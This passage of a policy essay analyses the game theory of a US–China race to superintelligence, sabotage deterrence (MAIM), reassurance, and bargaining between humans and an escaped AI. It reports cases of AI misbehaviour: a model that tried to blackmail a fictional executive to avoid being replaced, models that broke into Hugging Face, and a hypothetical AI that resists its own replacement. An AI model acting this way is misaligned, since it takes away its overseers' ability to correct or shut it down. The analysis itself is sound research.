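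Tan says that his result differs from RAND's because Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before a race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given. That assumption is reasonable for a state that is certain its rival won't stop, but it is a mistake if the rival is racing only because the state is. Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing. He suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause, or having the winner share the prize. Between states, sharing looks more practical, because no court could make a superpower pay damages.

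#### Restraint over time

Most of these models let each side choose only once, but real competitors can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading company gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies race if the risk is low, keep to the pace of safety research if it is high, and may do either in between.

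If racing at full speed makes both companies' profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can, slowing AI to the pace of safety research lowers that growth by 5 percentage points. For two evenly matched companies, slowing down is worthwhile once racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5 per cent a year. This holds even if no government forces them to slow down and they care only about their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

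They find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most advanced models, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing about a rival's progress makes matters worse. The results differ because teams in a race with only one decision can't respond to each other, so they use what they know about a rival's position to judge how much safety to sacrifice. If the race is long, each side can use that knowledge to catch the other cheating and respond.

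#### Whether leaders think the risk is high

Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising and that a pause may therefore be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. This evidence is rather old, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

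Concern has grown more clearly inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But governments would have to agree on a pause between states, so their estimates of q and r matter most.

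### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs held by supporters of a race are reasons not to race. The title alludes to the Manhattan Project-like programme that the congressional commission had recommended the month before. Supporters of such a programme believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they assume that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument.

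A decisive advantage would probably have to come suddenly. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up, or would see defeat coming and interfere. The most likely cause of a sudden jump is AI that rapidly improves itself. But rapid self-improvement would also leave people the least time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army in the world.

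The prize and the danger therefore grow together. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be so powerful that the +10 in the worked example is far too low has reason to raise q and r as well. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it does not require a pessimistic view of AI in general. It applies less to a state that expects modest military benefits from AI, but such a state also has less reason to race.

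Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival that expected to lose the race might sabotage or attack the project, and that even a controlled superintelligence could give a handful of people power over their own country. Secrecy would not solve the problem of the rival, because its spies might still steal the research and erase the lead, and if they couldn't, the rival would have more reason to attack.

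Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" that overlaps with this. If the United States races, it might be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new. It is also the only one a state would still face if it were certain to win and safe from attack. Racing increases this third risk by taking time, money and staff away from safety research, and by making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

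Winning a race may not end it, either. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, and that the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever. The owner of a superintelligence might prevent such a race by stopping anyone else from building one, as a supporter of racing could argue, but only if the owner controlled it.

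#### How much trust a pause would need

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough.

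The worked example required 70 per cent. The difference depends on how much a state gains from mutual restraint over racing alone, and how much it loses if it is the only one holding back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the gain is 8 and the loss is 1. In the worked example, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2.3. A state needs less trust as the danger of racing rises. If q is 15 per cent and r is 20 per cent, for example, a state in the worked example needs to be only about 23 per cent sure of its rival.

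But states need much more trust if their leaders dread defeat as much as extinction. If the payoff for holding alone is −100 instead of −10, a state that puts q and r at 10 and 15 per cent should hold only if it is nearly 99 per cent sure that its rival will too. Some leaders may feel this way, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" suggests. But Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped develop the atomic bomb, as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity.

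They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds. The decision depends on the 20 per cent estimate, which inspections could change. If the United States became convinced that the chance of China building it was only 5 per cent, it would hold off by the same reasoning.

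Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and they expect it to look different from ordinary civilian AI. That difference would help, because arms control tends to fail when inspectors can't check one weapon without learning the secrets of others.

The second point was easier to believe in 2024. By late 2026, companies openly trying to build superintelligence were also selling some of the most widely used commercial models. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what kind of model is training inside it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An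 agreement might therefore gain years for safety research without being a permanent solution.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing usually don't deny that AI could escape control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects their position, which it reconstructs as resting on four main assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on which state gets this advantage, and some other state is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, the choice of whether to race looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters then need to explain why racing wouldn't make a loss of control much more likely.

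Aschenbrenner answered in 2024 that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months fixing a safety problem and still be first, but if it is only a few weeks ahead, it can't stop to fix one without risking its lead. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would let it "cash in" part of its advantage to get safety right, especially during an intelligence explosion. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

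The formulas of Roussel and colleagues partly support him. A leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides took equal care should pause, even while its rival races, if a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. This again assumes that the loser gets nothing. For evenly matched states, the threshold was 8.9, so a large lead justifies pausing to avoid a much less severe catastrophe.

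But pausing alone still reduces the same leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, and the careful state loses to the careless one in more than a third of cases. The rival keeps racing unless a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The plan works best with a very large lead, but in January 2026 experts estimated that the United States was only a few months ahead of China.

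The leader must also be willing to use up its lead on safety work. Competitive pressure continues after a country gets ahead, and some officials would see each month spent on safety as a month given to China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would regard safety as an important goal. They add that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then impose its terms without unacceptable losses.

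Another argument for speed is that safety research depends on progress in AI. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, researchers need capable systems to study, because results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and capable systems could also do some of the research. This is partly right, since researchers could hardly have learnt how models behave during a real break-in from models too weak to carry one out. But it is a reason to build better models eventually, not necessarily as quickly as possible. Anthropic spent about six weeks reinterpreting a handful of incidents, and in a race the next model might have arrived before the company finished.

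### One race or two

These arguments came up at a June 2025 hearing of the U.S. House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (U.S. House of Representatives, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, described AI as a strategic technology at the centre of a new Cold War. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would seek to "surveil and suppress us". He had moved from presenting AI as an adversary to presenting it as a Chinese weapon, although he also said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe.

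Jack Clark of Anthropic said in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that America could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. He told the committee that in an extreme test, Anthropic's own model had sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. Other companies' models had behaved similarly. He said of this kind of risk, "We can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China."

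In the worked example's terms, Clark was saying that q depends on who is racing. If the risk were 2 per cent with an American project and 15 per cent with a Chinese one, an American victory would be safer for everyone, including the Chinese. But this supports racing only if an American victory would stop the Chinese project, or if China would carry on regardless. Otherwise, if America races, it adds a second project to the first.

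Clark's evidence about China was also mostly about misuse. When Anthropic tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 24 expert questions about biological weapons, the model refused only 4, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. This shows that DeepSeek took fewer precautions against malicious users, but not that a Chinese model would be more likely to escape its developers. A year later, the models that broke into Hugging Face were American. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated and published what went wrong, which is an advantage, but the incidents make it harder to say that the risk is manageable in the United States.

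Mark Beall, who had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the same hearing that the United States was in two races. The first is with China for an economic, military and geopolitical edge, which he called the ancient game of great power politics "played with new pieces". He wanted the United States to win it by adopting AI faster, deregulating and tightening controls on chips. The second is the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". For this he proposed a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

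Clark and Beall agreed on much, including the export controls, but differed mainly on what there was to win. Clark thought America had to win the race to powerful AI and then make it safe. Beall took the same view of ordinary AI, but thought superintelligence might threaten both countries whoever built it. His distinction fits the worked example well, since q and r are close to zero in the race for ordinary AI, where the prisoner's dilemma applies, but may be high enough in the race for superintelligence to make restraint rational.

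The two races are difficult to keep apart. A coding agent that gives a country's software industry an edge can also speed up AI research, so deregulation and acceleration in Beall's first race may bring the second one closer. His distinction would be more useful if governments could separate the systems in one race from those in the other, for instance by limiting the use of AI to improve AI.

Beall also noted that the outcome of a race depends on relative speed. A country can keep its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. If chip controls work, they could provide the time that Aschenbrenner wanted without hurrying American developers, though they may also make the rival more suspicious and less willing to negotiate.

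Anthropic was still arguing in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also reports Anthropic's view that a slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to take part. The two positions are compatible if a lead gives democracies the means to negotiate a slowdown, but they conflict if China sees the pursuit of that lead as proof that the Americans will never slow down.

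### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case for racing assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that China wants advanced AI, but he claims that its government has not prioritized reaching superintelligence first and using it to dominate the world.

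Rendall and colleagues find little evidence in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies that favour competition and know more about AI than the officials they advise. In earlier arms races, groups in that position exaggerated foreign threats. Some of today's advocates may be doing so deliberately, while others probably believe what they say.

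The American government hasn't always behaved as if it were in such a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to let China buy chips that help build superintelligence if it believed that the first country to build it would rule the world.

There is also evidence on the other side. In 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. At the June 2025 hearing, Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in a single year. He also recalled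 that in 2018, Xi Jinping, China's leader, gave a televised speech with a well-known book on machine learning on the shelf behind him.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The bookshelf shows an interest in AI, which nobody disputes, and the smuggled chips would be just as useful for ordinary commercial AI. Wu's announcement is the strongest of the three because it names superintelligence as the goal, but it is a company's plan, and several American companies have the same goal though their government hasn't adopted it. Still, a secret state programme would leave few public traces, so the lack of official statements doesn't rule one out.

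Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, told the committee that China is a "fast follower", a country that adopts other people's innovations and improves on them. That description fits much of this evidence. He concluded that the United States shouldn't let its fears slow it down, or China would overtake it.

But a follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. If China is mainly building on American research, the faster the American programme moves, the more China has to build on. If the United States stopped altogether, China could still overtake it, so this isn't an argument for stopping without an agreement. It does suggest that the United States has more influence over the race than the usual argument allows. Rendall and colleagues fear that this influence could be harmful, and that talk of a race could persuade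 China to start one.

A government that can't establish its rival's aims could also prepare for several outcomes at once. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country is ahead, without trying to win the race or slow it. This would include making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter hostile military AI. Such measures would be useful even if China turned out not to be racing. They would help most against AI that a rival government still controlled, and much less against a superintelligence outside anyone's control.

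## How the framing changes deterrence between states

A government that fears losing the race can also threaten to wreck its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy on this threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They call the strategy mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

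### How MAIM would work

The argument is that a state in control of a superintelligence could use it to dominate or destroy other states. If the state lost control of it, the AI itself would threaten everyone. Other states therefore have reason to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. Each superpower can stop the other's project, so each has reason not to bid for dominance.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of the proposal, argues that the threat is practical. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on its models.

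A state would start with mild measures and give its rival a chance to back down before each harsher one. David Abecassis, who criticises the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), describes an escalation ladder that runs roughly as follows:

1. The state spies on the rival's AI projects.
2. It sabotages them covertly, for instance by interfering with the training of a model.
3. It openly attacks data centres over the internet.
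4. It attacks them physically, perhaps with missiles.
5. It attacks things that have nothing to do with AI, which could mean general war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on this ladder in advance, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill few people. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Like Katzke and Futerman, they see this rapid self-improvement as a likely route both to a decisive lead and to a loss of control.

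Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), but it works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state following MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike. It doesn't require attribution either, since a government that expects sabotage of its data centres has reason for caution even if it would never learn who did it. MAD has lasted for decades, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

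### Two reasons to threaten a rival

The fear that a rival's AI will obey and the fear that it won't can both justify sabotage, but they call for different policies. Hendrycks and Khoja write that superintelligence would not be "a mere tool", and that even the allies of a state attempting a recursion would have good reason for concern. Britain, for example, has much less to fear from American dominance than China does, but an escaped American system would put both in the same danger.

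| | If the fear is dominance | If the fear is loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose projects are dangerous? | The leading rival's | Anyone's, including allies' and one's own |
| Does building one's own AI help? | Yes, it narrows the gap | No, it adds another project that could fail |
| Does stealing the rival's model help? | Yes, it restores the balance | No, it creates another copy to control |
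| Does a promise not to misuse the AI help? | Yes, if the other side believes it | No, because the operator may not be able to keep it |
| What would make sabotage unnecessary? | Roughly equal capabilities, or reliable limits on use | Good evidence that the system is safe, or a halt |

A government can fear both losing control of AI and a rival's dominance, and its treatment of its own AI industry is a clue to which fear is stronger. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, argues that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown. This is plausible if China fears a loss of control. If it fears only American dominance, it would benefit most from continuing while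 the United States stopped, so Washington would have more reason to distrust an offer of mutual restraint.

### Red lines that are hard to see

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the point at which a state will carry out its threat. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, other states must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. He doubts that a ban on fully automated AI research would meet these conditions. A state that noticed such research might have little time left to react. The rival could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. And because training a model to write software usually also makes it better at AI research, a company could approach the line without meaning to.

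Companies have since moved closer to that line. Rendall and colleagues reported that AI agents had a crucial role in engineering AI by October 2026, and no obvious event would mark the point at which that role became complete.

Governments also have trouble telling how much progress their rivals have made. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress if much of it comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less hardware than its American competitors. Governments could also overestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Better spying would reduce such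 errors, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its research too, and the rival can't tell which the spy intends.

Inspections might solve the problem, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's paper calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. A state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as a port or a power station, but that would be an unprecedented kind of blackmail.

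Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a recursion could begin inside a data centre without any visible change outside it.

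What a state needs to observe also depends on what it fears. If it fears a rival's dominance, it has to estimate how far ahead the rival is, but if it fears a loss of control, it has to know how well the rival's developers can control their system. The latter is harder because the developers may be wrong about it themselves.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check these more easily, without having to judge whether a particular model was dangerous. But such a line would hold back advanced AI in general, along with its benefits, so it suits people who fear a loss of control better than people who fear a particular country. He begins his paper with a similar proposal from 2023, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to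 bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country that hadn't joined.

### Whether sabotage would work

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Destroying the hardware is difficult too. Abecassis says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. He has also watched players sabotage each other in simulations of a US–Chinese AI race, and so far they have slowed AI development but not stopped it. The simulations are weak evidence, since the results depend on what the organisers and players believe about sabotage. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, also doubts that sabotage would delay development by more than a few months. He expects human saboteurs to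 become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a deeper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state, because giving in means losing its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. The state therefore has little to lose by continuing and hoping the sabotage fails.

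Whether the threat of sabotage deters a government can depend heavily on how likely that government thinks its own AI is to escape control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence project costs 1 and is worth 10 if it succeeds. If sabotage would stop it 80 per cent of the time, going ahead is still worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, and giving up is worth 0. The government would give up only if sabotage worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose it also sees an 8 per cent chance that a finished system would escape control and cause a loss of 100. Finishing the project is then worth only 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2, so a 17 per cent chance of successful sabotage is enough to make going ahead worse than giving up. Unreliable sabotage may therefore deter a government that is already nervous about its own AI, but it would do little to deter a confident one, which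 is more likely to need deterring.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a government that won't stop. It would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose methods that alarm its rivals less than a recursion would. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences once it expected other states to respond.

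Delaney describes a subtler kind of sabotage. China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim that it had, to deter the United States from using the model for military purposes. This would work well if China feared American dominance, because a weapon that its owner doesn't trust is of little use. But it would be a terrible way to address fears of losing control of AI, because China would be making a powerful system less reliable and hoping that the Americans were too cautious to run it.

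Delay also helps more against another state's lead in AI than against a loss of control. A rival six months behind might catch up if sabotage sets the leader back six months. But delay makes a loss of control less likely only if someone uses the time to make AI safer, and a company under attack might spend it on guards, secrecy and spare data centres instead.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

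States might also be afraid to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mild sabotage might fail, leaving them to choose between giving up and threatening something worse. Abecassis thinks that to be strong enough, MAIM would probably need threats against targets outside the AI industry, which would make it much more dangerous.

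Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, so threatening to disrupt it is self-defence. They say the risk of a premature attack comes from the race to superintelligence, and that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. This is a fair answer if the alternative is sabotage without rules. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, and a government that considers such attacks legitimate may order one on less evidence.

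Arnold describes how the fear of attack could reinforce itself. If state A suspects that state B thinks A is close to superintelligence, A will expect B to attack and may decide to strike first. B can follow the same reasoning, so it has a motive to strike even earlier. This can happen even if neither state is close to superintelligence.

In his own chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller is less worried about preventive attacks, which are meant to weaken a rival before it becomes too strong. Leaders would launch one only if they wanted to stop the rival and thought force was a good way to do it. They tend to avoid large risks when they recognise them, and China might be content to remain a fast follower. Mueller worries more about small attacks that the victim can't trace, because a threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who doesn't expect to be caught.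 Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race. It might accept damage to its own AI industry in return for damaging the leading state's, as a chess player would give up a rook for a queen.

The leading state might also attack others to keep its monopoly on AGI, a possibility for which Mueller cites his RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place work by Burdette and colleagues at the sceptical end of the debate about the overall danger, and Hendrycks at the other end. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer the sceptics that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake, and that states can't rely for their security on the hope that automated AI research will fail.

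Delaney puts numbers on the disagreement, with China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. He treats the three as largely independent, though he admits that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back. His first estimate covers the fear of a misaligned American superintelligence as well as the fear of American domination, because he thinks the former would be no better for China than the latter.

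### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

China has much less to fear from American dominance if its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Fearon, whose essay is in the same collection as Mueller's, thinks they would. A state would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of another country's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence to make them useless. He considers both very unlikely, even with superintelligence.

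A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Even a highly intelligent AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success, because it would lack the data. The defender can make the attack harder still by using decoys, keeping its command systems off any network, and choosing its moves at random, which no intelligence can predict without detailed information about the random process.

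Missile defence also can't stop bombs that arrive by other means. Russia, apparently worried about American defences, has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon doubts that enormous economic growth would help the attacker either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

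This is a strong argument because the attacker needs near certainty and the defender needs only a few surviving bombs. It is less reassuring about the transition, since Fearon grants that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces until states adapted, and that the arms race to restore them could be dangerous. If governments hid bombs in one another's cities, they would still deter each other, but there would be many more opportunities for accidents. Leaders who think AI is about to make their weapons useless may also attack, even if Fearon is right.

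Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency. His argument therefore weakens the case for sabotage to prevent dominance but doesn't affect the case for sabotage to prevent loss of control. Nuclear-armed submarines deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and an escaped AI might not have any.

One of his remarks applies to both. He writes that if superintelligence gave its owner godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. The only rational policy would be to destroy such work everywhere. So the distinction between a dangerous rival project and a safe domestic one holds only if the AI is powerful enough to frighten foreigners but not so powerful that citizens should fear it too.

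### Reassuring a rival

A leading state can also try to make sabotage unnecessary. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show restraint, meaning that it would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". Their proposal concerns how the United States would use its lead, since they do not count forgoing superintelligence as restraint.

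Restraint doesn't have to convince a rival completely. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then trample China. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 per cent. If China would start a war only to avoid a risk above 8 per cent, America only needs to lower China's estimate of being trampled from 40 to 30 per cent, which brings the overall risk down to 7.5 per cent.

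Patell and Guest give two reasons why even a modest promise is hard to make credible. The first is that AI would change how much power America has. A president who breaks a promise today might lose trade or anger allies, but these losses could seem trivial to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. An aggressive government could therefore act friendly, wait for its advantage and then break its word. American voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. The second reason is that intentions change. Even if China trusted the current president, it would have to consider the next one, and how overwhelming power might change either of them.

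Their options range from diplomacy and rules about the use of force to hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. Most wouldn't reduce the risk of a loss of control. If China in the example sees a separate 10 per cent chance that America will lose control of its system, even a promise that China believes completely leaves the risk above 8 per cent. Limits on who can order the AI to attack don't help if it acts without orders. Hardware limits are more promising, provided the AI can't get round them, because an AI that lacks a dangerous capability can't use it for anyone.

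Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions they train a model on, but this could make a loss of control worse. Delaney describes a strong version, in which the AI must refuse to help America overthrow foreign governments and must also block any attempt to build a new AI without the same safeguard. This might reassure China about a future president, but the AI would resist its own government's attempts to replace it, which is what people who fear a loss of control want to prevent. If the training went slightly wrong, the Americans might be unable to correct it.

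Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint to threats of preventive war, and wants both countries to practise it. Mutual restraint could also address a loss of control if it covered how states build AI as well as how they use it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, outlines such an arrangement in the RAND collection. States would agree on safety and security standards, and auditors would check that developers met them. The arrangement would also account for how large companies and countries used their computing power, leaving little for secret projects. A state that broke the rules might lose access to advanced chips or face an embargo. A coalition would threaten military action only in extreme cases, such as a developer removing human oversight from AI systems that do high-risk research.

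Brundage distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the coalition would enforce standards that everyone knew in advance. Its members would also have to meet those standards. The United States could hardly threaten a Chinese data centre for running unsupervised AI research while an American company was doing the same.

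## Whether an AI could be deterred or bargained with

Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint are meant to influence governments, and they may not work. But a government facing an AI system that had escaped its developers, or could resist them, would have to deal with the system itself. It might threaten the system or offer it a settlement, as it would with a hostile state. Political scientists' standard model of why hostile states usually settle but sometimes fight helps show how an AI would differ.

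### The bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why two states fight when both know beforehand that they will suffer losses. Whatever the result, both would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. The usual explanations, such as the lack of a world government or each side's hope of gain, don't account for their failure to reach such an agreement.

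He illustrates the problem with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has a 50 per cent chance of getting the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 on average to each person, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

Goldstein applies this model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources in dispute. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A, so A will accept no smaller share in a peace deal. War is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, so B will let A have at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer any division between these limits, called the bargaining range, to war. The range has width d, so there is more room for a deal when war would be more destructive.

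If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, both would prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent to fighting. If A's chance of winning is only 30 per cent, the range falls to between 24 and 44 per cent. Being weaker gets A a worse deal, but doesn't by itself cause a war.

Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the sides can divide what they are fighting over, and that neither side enjoys gambling. He thinks states can divide almost anything if they try, for instance by adding money to the deal or by holding a lottery, as Mafia bosses have done to share out building contracts. He also doubts that many leaders have been gamblers, with Hitler as a possible exception.

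An AI's attitude to risk is harder to be confident about. Suppose an AI values a share of the resources at the square of its size, so that half of them are worth a quarter as much to it as all of them. An even chance of winning the 80 per cent that survives a war is then worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to the AI, and it would need about 57 per cent of the resources in a deal to match that. Humans still need 40 per cent, which leaves about 3 per cent to bargain over instead of 20. An AI slightly more willing to gamble would prefer war to any deal humans could accept.

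In Fearon's account, rational states go to war mainly because they have different information about who would win and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose again that war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Humans think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, while the AI puts the human chance at 50 per cent. Humans demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the resources, and the AI demands at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. These minimum demands add up to 1.12, which is more than the total available, so they fight.

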